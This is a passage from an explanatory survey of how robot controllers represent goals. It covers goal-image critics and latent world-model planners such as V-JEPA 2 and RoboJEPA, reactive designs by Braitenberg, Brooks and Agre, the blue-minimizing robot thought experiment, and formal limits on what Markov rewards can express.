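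Suppose γ is 0.9 and the mug stays on the coaster once it is pushed there. If the mug arrives with the fifth action, the discounted probability is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If it arrives with the twentieth, the probability is 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, and if it never arrives, the probability is zero. These values equal 1 − γ times the discounted return for a reward of 1 whenever the mug is on the coaster, so the critic has learned a value function without anyone writing a reward.

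This also deals with the sunlight, at least for an ideal critic. If the goal picture is brighter than the room, the chance of reproducing it falls by the same factor for every push, so the ranking of the pushes stays the same. A real critic only approximates the ideal and can be wrong about pictures unlike its training data.

The method seems to benefit from much deeper networks. Most reinforcement learning uses networks of two to five layers, but Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers. The agents received no rewards or demonstrations and had to explore from scratch. On simulated walking and manipulation tasks, greater depth improved performance 2 to 50 times, and the deeper networks also learned different kinds of behaviour. A real robot arm couldn't easily collect as much experience as these simulated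 agents did.

### Planning in a learned feature space

Software can predict what each action would lead to and pick the one whose result looks most like the goal, instead of learning a value for each action. The predictor is a world model, a network that estimates how the robot's observations will change in response to its actions. *V-JEPA 2* includes a robot version, V-JEPA 2-AC, that works this way. "JEPA" stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, meaning that the network predicts features without generating the future image.

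The researchers at Meta first trained the feature network on more than a million hours of internet video. They then fixed its weights and trained a predictor with about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm steered remotely by a person. They used no labels for the task or for success. The feature network divides each picture into a 16 by 16 grid of patches and gives 1,408 numbers for each patch. The predictor learned to predict the next frame's features from the current features, the gripper's position and an action.

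The software searches for good actions with the cross-entropy method. It draws random plans and scores each one by adding up the absolute differences between its predicted features and the goal's. It then draws new plans near the best ones and repeats. The arm carries out the first action of the best plan, then the camera takes a new picture and planning starts again.

In one comparison, the software drew 800 candidates in each of ten rounds and took 16 seconds to choose an action. The same kind of search with Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per action with only a tenth as many candidates.

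V-JEPA 2-AC was tested on arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data. It was compared with Octo, a policy that takes goal images and outputs actions directly, which had been trained further on the same robot dataset with hindsight relabelling. Each figure below is an average over 20 trials, ten in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
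| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Small differences mean little with so few trials, but the advantage in picking and placing is too large to be luck. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning versus relabelling, because the two systems also differ in their networks and earlier training. The pick-and-place figures also depended on extra help from the researchers, who supplied three pictures showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The software worked towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4.

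*V-JEPA 2* describes the simplest task, moving the gripper to a position, as a form of visual servoing. In one test, the best-scoring movement was about half as long as the one needed to reach the goal. As in a servoing system with a wrong depth estimate, the arm could still get there because each new picture showed the remaining distance. The system was sensitive to the camera's position because it had to work out from the picture alone which way "left" and "forwards" were. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

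### The 2026 successors

*RoboJEPA*, published by Meta in October 2026, is the direct successor to V-JEPA 2-AC and has the strongest results on a real arm when given only a picture of the final goal. Its predictors have up to 8 billion parameters, and its training data contain 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot, more than 100 times as much as for V-JEPA 2-AC. The largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping, 50% at lifting and 27% at picking and placing. V-JEPA 2-AC did much better at picking and placing, but it had three pictures to follow.

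In simulation, *RoboJEPA* found that models needed about a hundred times as much training computation to push an object towards a target as to move the gripper to one. They could move the gripper after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training. In the pushing task, the arm had to return to where it started, so the current and goal images differed only in the object's position. No model succeeded until training reached about 10²² operations, although any movement of the object towards its target counted as a success.

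More training may not be enough, because part of the difficulty comes from scoring plans by their closeness to the goal. To push a mug to the right, an arm that starts on the mug's right has to go round to its left, which moves the gripper away from where it will finish. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead will score the detour as a move in the wrong direction. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured the effect on 16 simulated tasks. Their planner looked five steps ahead, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. They replaced the learned model with the simulator, whose predictions are exact, and scored each plan by the true distance of the hand and objects from the target. The planner succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time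 at twenty steps, so better predictions would hardly have helped.

Making the predictor 81 times larger did not extend the useful range either. Looking further ahead raised success on full tasks from 30% to 47% with the same amount of computation. Supplying a new goal image for every five steps raised success to 76%. But Alrasheed and colleagues took these images from an expert's run of the same episode, so a robot could use them only if someone had already done the task.

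Learned features can also leave out the object altogether. Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, tested a small world model that solves 98% of trials on a standard task, pushing a large T-shaped block. On a new task with several small objects, it succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials. Random actions changed only 0.37% of the picture per step in the new task, versus 0.64% in the old one. A network could therefore predict the next features almost perfectly while ignoring both the objects and the pusher, and the researchers could not recover either the objects or the pusher from the features.

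To address this, they also trained the network to work out which action came between two successive sets of features, so the features had to contain some information about what the robot did. Success rose to 35% overall, but only to 16% on the pushing tasks where the arm had to steer the object, and it stayed at zero on the hardest ones. Without this extra training, features from a network already trained on ordinary images gave only 5% success. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, combined the same extra task with training that ties the features to the robot's measured position and motion. Their model reached 98% success on the T-shaped block and 87% on a cube task.

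*Slot-JEPA* (2026) organises the features by object instead of by image patch. On four kinds of simulated manipulation, planning with these features succeeded 86.1% of the time, compared with 35.2% for the later version of V-JEPA's features that *RoboJEPA* also uses. Part of the gain comes from a better predictor, which raised success to 58.3% with the original patch features. Comparing images patch by patch gave weak guidance when the gripper was far from the goal, the same defect as in the pixel table.

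The two repairs can also work together. *Time-to-Goal* (Yu, 2026) left a world model's features and predictor unchanged but replaced the distance between features with a learned estimate of how near in time one state is to another. This raised average success on four navigation and manipulation benchmarks from 32.7% to 63.0%. A learned time estimate isn't always the better choice. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) uses one for moving between rooms and for reaching, but keeps the plain feature distance for the two tasks that involve handling a block or a cube.

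### Irrelevant details in the goal picture

A planner that adds up differences from the goal picture over 256 patches treats everything in the picture as part of the goal, including the direction of the mug's handle and the pose of the arm. If the mug covers four patches, it contributes under 2% of the terms in the sum. When a person wants only the mug moved, the planner may also return the arm to its pose in the picture.

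Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, reduce this problem by asking for two pictures, one from before the task and one from after. Writing ψ for the features of a picture, their software compares two changes:

ψ(now) − ψ(start) and ψ(after) − ψ(before).

Subtraction removes much of what the before and after pictures share, such as the colour of the walls, and leaves roughly the change the person wants. The score is the cosine of the angle between the example's difference and the robot's, so it is highest when both scenes have changed in the same direction.

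### Who makes the picture

Cui and colleagues also raise a more basic objection, which is that someone usually has to finish a job before it can be photographed, leaving little reason to use a robot. Even in the *RoboJEPA* tests, a person had to place the object by hand to make the goal picture.

Cui and colleagues' method compares changes, so the example pictures can come from outside the robot's own surroundings. They tried internet photographs and hand-drawn sketches in a simulated kitchen with a microwave, cupboard doors and stove knobs. The software had to find the recorded frames in which the robot had achieved the goal. With internet photographs and the best feature network, it did so about 14 times as often as random guessing. Pictures from the robot's own kitchen still worked better. When they used the method's score as a reward, a policy trained on flawed recordings reached 91%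 of an expert's return, compared with 81% for one that only imitated the recordings.

On real hand-held videos of people opening things, the network that had performed best in the kitchen did barely better than chance, though two others did clearly better. The method is also sensitive to anything that blocks the view, including the robot's arm, and it doesn't suit goals defined by an object's position. Opening a microwave door changes how it looks, but a mug looks much the same on the coaster as beside it, so the method would probably do badly on the mug task.

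The goal picture doesn't have to show the kind of scene the agent sees. Edwards, Sood and Isbell (2017), in *Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward Functions*, trained a network to match a simulated agent's view with a different kind of image, and used the strength of the match as the reward. One agent found a coloured room in a maze from a picture of a hand sign or of the sound waves of a spoken command. Another played a tune on a piano from its sheet music. The network picked out the right hand sign for an unfamiliar maze 98% of the time and the right sheet music 89% of the time. The method needed matched pairs for training and a new network for each kind of image. Some of these goal images are symbols rather than pictures of the goal, such as a hand sign that stands for the first letter of "green".

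Software can also make the goal image. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-Trained Text-to-Image Models Generate Visual Goals for Reinforcement Learning?*, edited the robot's own camera views to match a written instruction, such as removing marks from a table. They produced 1,024 edited images for each task, trained classifiers to distinguish these from the robot's recent views, and used the classifiers' output as the reward. No one has to do the task first, but a person gives the goal in words, as with the images of the near future that π0.7 generates.

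### Any mug, keep and avoid

A set of pictures can express a goal like "any mug" better than a single picture, because the software can look for what the pictures have in common. Singh, Gao and their colleagues trained their classifiers on such sets. Cui and colleagues found that adding example pictures generally improved the score, although the number needed varied by task.

Sets of pictures are less useful for telling a robot to keep something in a given state. "Put the mug on the coaster" and "keep the mug on the coaster while I wipe the table" have the same final picture. If someone moves the mug after it arrives, a planner that is still comparing pictures will push it back, but one that stopped at the first match will not. The picture doesn't specify which behavior is wanted, so the designer makes that choice in the software.

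It is even harder to specify what a robot should avoid with goal images. If the arm must not swing a full mug over an open laptop, the finished scene looks the same whether it took a safe route or a dangerous one, so more pictures of finished scenes don't help. Intermediate pictures could lead the arm round the laptop, but they would also commit it to one route, even if the laptop later moved. To exclude all the dangerous routes and no others, the designer has to supplement the pictures with a rule that penalizes those routes in the planner's score.

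## The view that a controller needs no goal inside it

A planner that works towards a goal image keeps the image in memory, and a thermostat keeps its setting. Other machines reliably reach a target without storing it. In the 1980s, several researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argued that much purposeful-looking behaviour works this way. On their view, the designers have the goal and choose rules that tend to achieve it, and the machine needs only those rules.

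As a rough test, a machine has a goal inside it if some part of it represents the intended result and a person could change that part without changing the rest. A thermostat passes because turning the dial changes only the target temperature.

### A vehicle that charges a lamp

In the 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary machines made of little more than sensors wired to motors. One has a light sensor at each front corner and a motor for each of its two wheels. A wire runs from each sensor to the motor on the opposite side, and that motor runs faster when more light hits the sensor.

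Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 6 and the right one 4, and each unit of light adds 1 cm/s to the speed of the opposite wheel. The right wheel then runs at 6 cm/s and the left at 4 cm/s. If the wheels are 10 cm apart, the vehicle starts turning left at about 11 degrees per second, and once the two readings match it drives straight at the lamp. Both wheels speed up as the light gets stronger, so the vehicle hits the lamp hard. Connecting the sensors to the wheels differently produces different behaviour.

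| Wires | Effect of more light on the motor | What the vehicle does near a lamp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crossed | Faster | Turns towards the lamp and speeds up |
| Straight | Faster | Turns away and slows down as it leaves |
| Straight | Slower | Turns towards the lamp and comes to rest near it |
| Crossed | Slower | Slows down near the lamp, turns away and drives off |

Braitenberg half-jokingly gave these behaviours names such as aggression, fear and love. His point was that people who see only the behaviour tend to guess at a more complicated mechanism than the real one.

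By the older tests, the charging vehicle has a goal. Light from the lamp corrects its course, which is what Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow required of a torpedo. If someone shoves it sideways, it turns back, so it also passes Powers's disturbance test. An engineer could describe it as holding the difference between its two sensor readings at a reference value of zero. But no part of the vehicle stores that zero, and it turns because one wheel is running faster than the other. To make it avoid lamps, a person has to swap the wires, which make up the whole controller.

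### Brooks's layered robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built real machines on similar lines. In a traditional design, the sensors feed a model of the surroundings, a planner searches the model for a plan, and the motors carry it out. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) instead divides the robot into activities that run in parallel, each with its own connection to the sensors and motors. On an early robot, the bottom layer steered away from obstacles, a second layer picked a random heading every so often, and a third headed for distant places. A higher layer could override signals in a lower one, but the lower one kept running, so the robot still swerved round a chair on its way down a corridor.

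*Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991) is a critique of Brooks that begins by setting out the case for this approach. It describes an artificial insect that eats sugar and has slow predators. The insect has separate modules for feeding, wandering, running away and stopping short. Each module is a small machine with a few internal states, and the wires between them determine which one controls the insect. When something looms ahead, the module for stopping short cuts off the others. The insect never predicts what any action would lead to, and its designer fixed the order of priority in the wiring, but it still seems to choose between several goals.

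Modules can cooperate without sending each other requests. In Kirsh's example of a robot that collects drink cans, the module that moves the hand takes over as soon as the camera image stops moving and shows a streak of red, so no other module has to signal that the robot has reached a can.

The main argument for building robots this way is that it takes less work and is more reliable. A model of the surroundings takes time to build and goes out of date. A robot that looks in the right places can use the surroundings themselves as its memory, and they are always current. It also needs to look at very little. As Kirsh explains, a robot in a building with standard doors might find them by detecting a top right corner and a bottom left corner in the right arrangement, as long as the robot stays upright and the doors stay standard. The hard part for the designer is finding such cues and deciding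 which module should control the robot when modules conflict.

*Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes a later reply in which Brooks accepts partial models of the world in these robots but rejects explicit representations of goals. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, however, Brooks lists goals and plans among the things that recent robots of this kind had demonstrated, though the robots did not use them in the traditional way. The claim consistent with both statements is that a robot needs no central description of its goal for the rest of the machine to consult.

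### A penguin, some bees and no names

A robot that only avoids things and wanders is a weak test of the view, because it has no job to finish. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program with more to do. The program plays a video game in which a penguin and a swarm of bees try to kill each other. A bee can sting the penguin or kick an ice cube at it, but the penguin can only kick ice cubes at the bees. The bees change direction at random every few seconds, so a plan made in advance soon fails.

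Pengi picks out objects by their position relative to the player and their role in its current activity. An ordinary program of the time would have given each object a name, such as BEE-34, and kept a list of facts about it. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, calls Pengi's approach deictic representation, after the linguists' term for words like "this" and "here", whose reference depends on who is speaking and where. For example, Pengi keeps track of the-bee-on-the-other-side-of-this-ice-cube-next-to-me. If another bee takes that position, Pengi treats it the same way.

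The hyphenated phrases are labels for human readers, and the program doesn't use them. Pengi's visual system places markers on points of interest in the picture and can move them in simple ways, such as sliding one along until it meets something. The results go to a decision circuit made entirely of logic gates and wires, with no memory of its own. If the marked bee is closer to the ice cube than the penguin is, the circuit moves the penguin out of the way, because the bee could reach the cube first and kick it.

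Pengi uses its best trick when no ice cube is in line with a bee. It kicks one cube so that it slides into another and stops in line with the bee, then goes round behind the first cube and kicks it again. Pengi makes the second kick only because a cube is now in line with a bee, although the two kicks together look like a plan. It would do the same if the cube had been there all along, and it would do something else if another bee flew into range first. Agre reports that Pengi played slightly better than he did and won from time to time.

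A mug-pusher could work the same way. One rule would be to push whenever the mug is between the gripper and the coaster, and another would be to move to the side of the mug opposite the coaster whenever it isn't. These rules produce the detour that a planner looking a few steps ahead scores as a move in the wrong direction. But they work only because somebody who understood pushing wrote them, just as Agre and Chapman wrote Pengi's routines by hand.

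Pengi supports a weaker claim than the charging vehicle does. Agre accepts that a player's activity must be organised towards goals, and the marker on the bee Pengi is attacking is a sort of target, though Pengi drops it when a better opportunity appears. But no part of Pengi represents winning the game.

### What this saves

The saving in computation is clearest in a program that Chapman wrote in a day to answer a criticism by Matthew Ginsberg. Ginsberg had argued that a controller that reacts directly to its sensors needs a prepared response for every situation, and that the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Just 20 on-off sensors produce about a million situations.

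Ginsberg's test case was stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) with Blockhead, which copies any stack of blocks that a person puts at the right of a simulated table. Its decision circuit has 152 logic gates and acts correctly in all of the roughly 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements of the example's 45 blocks.

Blockhead first puts a marker on the bottom block of the stack to be copied and reads its letter. It finds another block with that letter and puts a second marker on it. A third marker moves from there to the top of whatever is piled above. If the second and third markers are in the same place, the block is free and Blockhead adds it to the copy. Otherwise it moves the top block to the table and checks again. After adding the block, it moves the first marker up one block in the original stack.

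The circuit never registers which blocks were in the way, so it treats all arrangements that differ only in that respect as the same. Chapman argues more generally that Ginsberg's calculation applies to an arbitrary rule, one with no pattern, and that the same calculation would show that vision is impossible. Useful tasks have patterns. A small amount of memory also helps, and Pengi and Blockhead both have some in the positions of their markers.

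Blockhead is also an unusual example of a goal specified without words. A person builds a stack for the program to copy, and the program stores no picture or description of it, only a marker showing how far it has got. If someone removed the original stack halfway through, Blockhead couldn't continue, but a planner with a stored goal image could.

A second advantage is that the same rule works for different objects. A rule about the-cup-I-am-drinking-from applies to whichever cup the agent is drinking from. A system with named objects has to state the rule for all cups and then match it to a particular cup, such as CUP-37, each time, which requires variables and a procedure for filling them in.

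*Pronomes in Behavior Nets* examines a related design by Pattie Maes that does without variables. It finds that an action like "move to", which serves many purposes, can require a prohibitive number of separate modules, because no single module can take the destination as an input.

### When it matters which mug

Agre gives an example of what can go wrong with roles. Agre was reading a newspaper at an outdoor café and put a coffee mug on it to hold it down in the breeze. When Agre later lifted the mug to drink, the pages started to blow away. The mug was filling two roles, the-cup-I-am-drinking-from and the paperweight, and nothing connected them. Agre's remedy is to register one more fact, that the cup is the same thing as the paperweight. This works, but it reintroduces object identity in cases where somebody has foreseen the need for it.

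Pengi would have trouble if one particular bee were especially dangerous, because it would have to keep track of that bee among others that look the same. Agre answers that people can hardly do this either. Anyone who tries to follow one of several identical monsters in a video game will usually lose it. People manage in daily life because the things they need to tell apart tend to look different, or because they mark them or keep them in a special place.

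The answer is convincing for bees, which are interchangeable, but less convincing for a household robot that has to return each guest's mug to its owner. If the mugs look alike, the robot could keep them in separate places. If they differ, for example by a chip in the handle, it has to remember the chip and whose mug it is, and that record serves as a name. Agre accepts that unique identities are sometimes useful but would leave them to natural language, which an agent can use alongside its deictic representations.

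Roles also limit attention. An agent has only one cup-I-am-drinking-from at a time, so it must deal with several cups in turn. Agre argues that this limit suits a body that can only be in one place, but admits that Pengi is an easy case because it sees the whole board.

### Instructions and pointing

Such an agent can take a goal from somebody else even though it holds no description of one, as Chapman's next program, Sonja, showed. *Vision, Instruction, and Action* (Chapman, 1990) describes Sonja, which plays another video game at the level of a competent beginner. It controls a warrior in a dungeon and can play without help, but a human adviser can give it instructions.

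In one example, the warrior stands outside a room that contains two amulets, with a third amulet beside her. The adviser says "Go in and get the amulet." Sonja does almost no grammatical analysis. It searches the picture for an amulet that fits the instruction, which rules out the one outside, and settles on the lower of the two in the room. A ghost blocks the way, so Sonja first kills it with throwing stars. A demon is also in the way, and the adviser says "Use a knife." Knives can open locks or kill monsters, and no locked door is in view, so Sonja throws a knife at the demon. When the warrior turns towards the lower amulet, the adviser says "No, the other one!" and Sonja goes for the upper one.

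The words in this exchange mostly direct Sonja's attention and select among actions it could already perform. They would mean little to a program that couldn't see the room. But Sonja must store an instruction while it deals with the ghost, and a person can change the stored instruction by speaking. By the test of a replaceable part, the stored instruction is a small goal inside the machine, which Sonja has because it accepts instructions from people.

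Pointing can pick out an object, as "the other one" does. A robot that fetches whatever a person lights up with a laser pointer needs a way to find the bright spot, but no name for the object or stored picture of it. The goal is the-thing-the-light-is-on, a deictic representation in Agre's sense, and the person selects the object by aiming the pointer.

A finger or a robot's arm doesn't put a bright spot on its target, so an observer has to infer what it points at. In *That and There*, Alikhani, Khalid and colleagues (2020) studied how people interpret a robot's pointing. People watched animations of a robot arm pointing at an object and then at a place to put it, sometimes with the words "Put that there", and judged whether a picture showed the right result. Across 7,290 responses, they were forgiving when the arm pointed at an object but much stricter when it pointed at a place. The researchers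 suggest that people accept any candidate that isn't significantly further from the line of pointing than the nearest one. A rough gesture is enough to pick out a mug with no other objects near it, but any spot on an empty table has other possible spots right beside it. If robots should read people's gestures the same way, pointing is well suited to choosing the mug but less suited to showing exactly where to put it.

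### The blue-minimizing robot

The best-known argument that such goals belong only to the makers is a thought experiment. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Alexander (2011) imagines a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward, sweeps the camera around, fires at any part of the scene where the blue value passes a threshold, and then moves on. An observer would probably say its goal is to rid the world of blue objects. Perhaps it is a surgical robot whose makers have dyed cancer cells blue.

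Suppose a grey projector casts a blue hologram into the room. The robot fires at the hologram, which has no effect, and ignores the projector, even though destroying it is the only way to remove the blue. Someone then fits the robot with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things look blue. The robot does nothing to prevent this, and afterwards it shoots yellow things. Alexander then adds a module with human-level intelligence that can watch the robot but cannot control its program. The module understands what is going wrong, but the robot behaves as before.

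Alexander concludes that the robot runs a program and isn't minimising anything. Removing blue was a goal of the people who wrote the program. He compares narrower descriptions that might fit better, such as minimising what looks blue to the camera except in the case of holograms, to overfitting a curve. We add each exception after seeing the behaviour, and it predicts nothing that we couldn't already predict from the program.

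Alexander's verdict seems right for this particular robot, because the program uses its colour threshold only to trigger a shot. The robot then moves on whether or not the blue has gone, while a thermostat goes on heating until the reading matches the setting. Someone who holds the older view could answer that the robot has a dial like a thermostat's, since it will destroy green things if a programmer changes "blue" to "green". But that change only affects which colour triggers a shot.

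That conclusion doesn't hold for every robot that behaves the same way. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai described a robot that plans. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change the cell's colour, and prefers futures with fewer blue cells. It would also fire at the hologram, because its model falsely predicts that the shot will work. An observer couldn't tell the two robots apart by watching them, but a programmer could by changing the planner's model to predict that shots have no effect on holograms. The planner would then stop wasting shots on them, whereas Alexander's robot has no prediction to change.

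Dai asked what the planning robot really wants, given that the world isn't a grid of coloured cells. One commenter thought it wants fewer blue cells according to its own model, even if no sensible goal about the real world corresponds to that. Another suggested that altering its camera would serve it just as well, though that would require a model that includes the camera. On either view, the robot has an internal goal about its model.

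Both robots go wrong when "blue" stops matching what the makers cared about. A designer could try to build a surgical robot that treats its reward for destroying blue cells as imperfect evidence of what the surgeons want, and notices that some healthy cells have taken up the dye while some cancerous ones haven't. It would fire only at cells that should be destroyed under all the likely goals, and ask the surgeons about the rest. As it became more capable, it would also have to allow for mistakes in their answers and for its own influence on those answers. No robot would do this by default, and it is unclear how it should decide when to ask, or how it could present its candidate goals so that surgeons could check them. It would also need a stored estimate of the goal that it can revise, which Alexander's robot lacks.

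### Kirsh's objection and the replies

According to Kirsh, Brooks and like-minded roboticists proposed that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts. Kirsh accepts that a surprising amount doesn't, and gives jigsaw puzzles as an example. A player can test a piece by trying it, and a correct piece never spoils a later move, so the player can rely on the puzzle itself for guidance. But Kirsh objects that this works only if the surroundings contain enough visible cues and no available move does serious damage later.

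Making tea for guests fails that condition. Pouring and stirring need only simple control, but somebody has to provide enough cups, water and biscuits for the number of people, and load the tray so that it survives the trip to the parlour. Not all the cues for these decisions are in view when somebody has to make them. Other cases depend on things people have been told. Someone who hears that a friend has broken both legs will look out for a person on crutches, and Kirsh argues that this requires a lasting record of the friend, to which new facts can be added.

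Kirsh argues that if the can-collecting robot grasps whatever has a red streak and a shiny round surface, it has learned nothing about coffee cups. Cans and cups share almost none of those small features, and the robot doesn't represent the more abstract level at which they are similar. Kirsh also disputes the claim that concepts are too slow for real-time action. People choose each word of a sentence from dozens of candidates within a few hundred milliseconds, and nobody doubts that concepts are involved.

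Sonja partly answers the objection about advice, since it acts on suggestions with no model of the dungeon. But its adviser talks only about things on the screen, so Sonja doesn't show how an agent could use advice about something out of view, such as the friend's broken legs. For tasks too intricate to improvise, Agre would let an agent consult a plan in something like natural language, as a cook consults a recipe. He thus concedes that some tasks need a description of what to do, although the description could stay on paper. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, judged Brooks's approach promising even for fully intelligent agents, though not for conscious ones, provided that cognitive science stops treating the mind as a central processor of representations.

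The argument about cups and cans is somewhat weaker now that networks trained on many objects can grasp unfamiliar ones without a designer listing the features. Their success doesn't show whether they contain the abstract representations that Kirsh thought necessary. Chapman conceded in 1989 that Pengi is tied to one game, doesn't improve with practice and can't detect some kinds of new situation. He blamed the program, not the approach, and thought that learning from practice might fix all three faults. He tried this in a program called WOMBAT, but it didn't work, so a person still had to design the wiring for each new task.

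## The view that a goal is a reward to be maximised

In reinforcement learning, a person writes only a reward function, and training shapes the controller, a job Chapman had to do by hand. According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward.

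### Reward as a complete account of goals

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, proposes the bolder hypothesis that perception, memory, language and other abilities of intelligence could all arise from maximising a single reward in a rich environment. It gives the example of a kitchen robot whose only reward measures cleanliness, which a person might judge by occasional inspection. To collect much reward, the robot has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, remember where things are, and perhaps encourage young children to make less mess. The paper's main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 0 until the last move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new opening sequences without being rewarded for them separately. But nobody has a rule for judging whether a kitchen is clean that is as exact as Go's rule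 for who has won. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) replies that a single number cannot produce all these abilities.

Sutton's older claim is only that every goal has a matching reward. This is trivially true when the goal is for the robot to follow a fixed rule of behaviour. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a designer can then give +1 for the action the rule prescribes and −1 for any other. But a designer who can write that reward already knows what the robot should do in every state. The claim becomes interesting when the designer knows which outcomes are better and leaves the robot to learn the behaviour in training.

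### Which preferences a reward can express

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) studied this second case. They treated a goal as a ranking of histories and gambles between them, where a history is a complete record of what an agent observed and did. They proved that some Markov reward (one that depends only on the latest observation and action) matches the ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions.

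| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | The designer can rank any two histories, or is indifferent | No verdict at all between a broken mug and a scratched table |
| Transitivity | The ranking has no cycles | Mug over bowl, bowl over plate, plate over mug |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option doesn't reverse their order | A limit on average breakages |
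| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one | Any risk of scalding a child, however small, outweighs any gain in speed |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the gap between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1 | Serving food is good if the robot washed its hands earlier and bad if it didn't |

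The first four conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee a utility *u*, a number for each whole history, such that the designer prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility. A designer could then define the reward for a step as the utility after it minus the utility before it. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth condition removes this dependence, because it makes the utility of a step *t* followed by a history *h* equal to

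u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

This is the discounted return written one step at a time, with a discount that may vary between steps. Suppose two continuations are worth 10 and 4, and γ(t) is 0.9. Discounting reduces their contributions to 9 and 3.6, so the gap narrows but the first is still better. Washing hands breaks the condition because it changes which continuation is better.

Limits on averages violate the independence condition. Suppose a café wants its robot to carry as many mugs as possible while breaking no more than one per shift on average. A careful routine carries 100 mugs per shift and breaks none, while a fast one carries 200 and breaks two. The café prefers the careful routine because the fast one exceeds the limit. Suppose instead that the robot tosses a coin before each shift and always uses the careful routine on tails. If it uses the fast routine on heads, it carries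 150 mugs and breaks one on average. That is within the limit and better than carrying 100, so the café prefers the fast routine on heads, although it rejected that routine on its own. No reward function can produce both preferences, because the expected return of the coin toss is the average of the two routines' expected returns.

Bowling and colleagues build a similar example and conclude that such objectives fall outside their notion of a goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting this excludes goals whose values a designer cannot always compare and trade against each other, because a reward function cannot express them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three kinds of task that cause problems: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do, such as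 staying able to return to its starting point. A limit on breakages is an ordinary thing to want from a robot, so the five conditions are most useful to an engineer as a list of goals that need something besides a reward.

### Tasks that need a memory

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, which can be any of the four. If the state records only the agent's position, no reward makes those four policies better than all the others.

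A smaller example shows why. Suppose a robot alternates between two tables whatever it does, and can wipe or polish each one. Its owner wants it to wipe one and polish the other, and doesn't mind which is which. Let w₁ and p₁ be the amounts that wiping and polishing the first table add to the return, and let w₂ and p₂ be the corresponding amounts for the second.

| Behaviour | Acceptable? | Return |
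| --- | --- | --- |
| Wipe the first, polish the second | Yes | w₁ + p₂ |
| Polish the first, wipe the second | Yes | p₁ + w₂ |
| Wipe both | No | w₁ + w₂ |
| Polish both | No | p₁ + p₂ |

The returns of the two acceptable behaviours add up to w₁ + p₁ + w₂ + p₂, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. The designer therefore can't pick numbers that make both acceptable behaviours score higher than both unacceptable ones.

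Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues devised an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task or reports that none exists. They ran it on tasks defined as random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Under nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer may therefore need to know where the robot will work before writing its reward.

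The usual reply is to give the agent a memory. If the state includes what the robot did at the last table, the designer can give a reward of 1 for taking the other action at the next. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others resolved the original example this way in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't yet received it. The state then needs only one extra fact, whether a request is pending.

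*Reward Machines* (2020) represents such memories as small diagrams of states and arrows. In the coffee task, a request would move the machine from "idle" to "pending", and a delivery would earn the reward and return the machine to "idle". Without an external memory, these machines can't keep an unlimited count, such as how many times the robot has visited a room. Storing the whole history would cover every case, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially. By the formula in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), an agent with ten states and four actions would have up to 14²⁰, or about 10²³, memory states after 20 steps.

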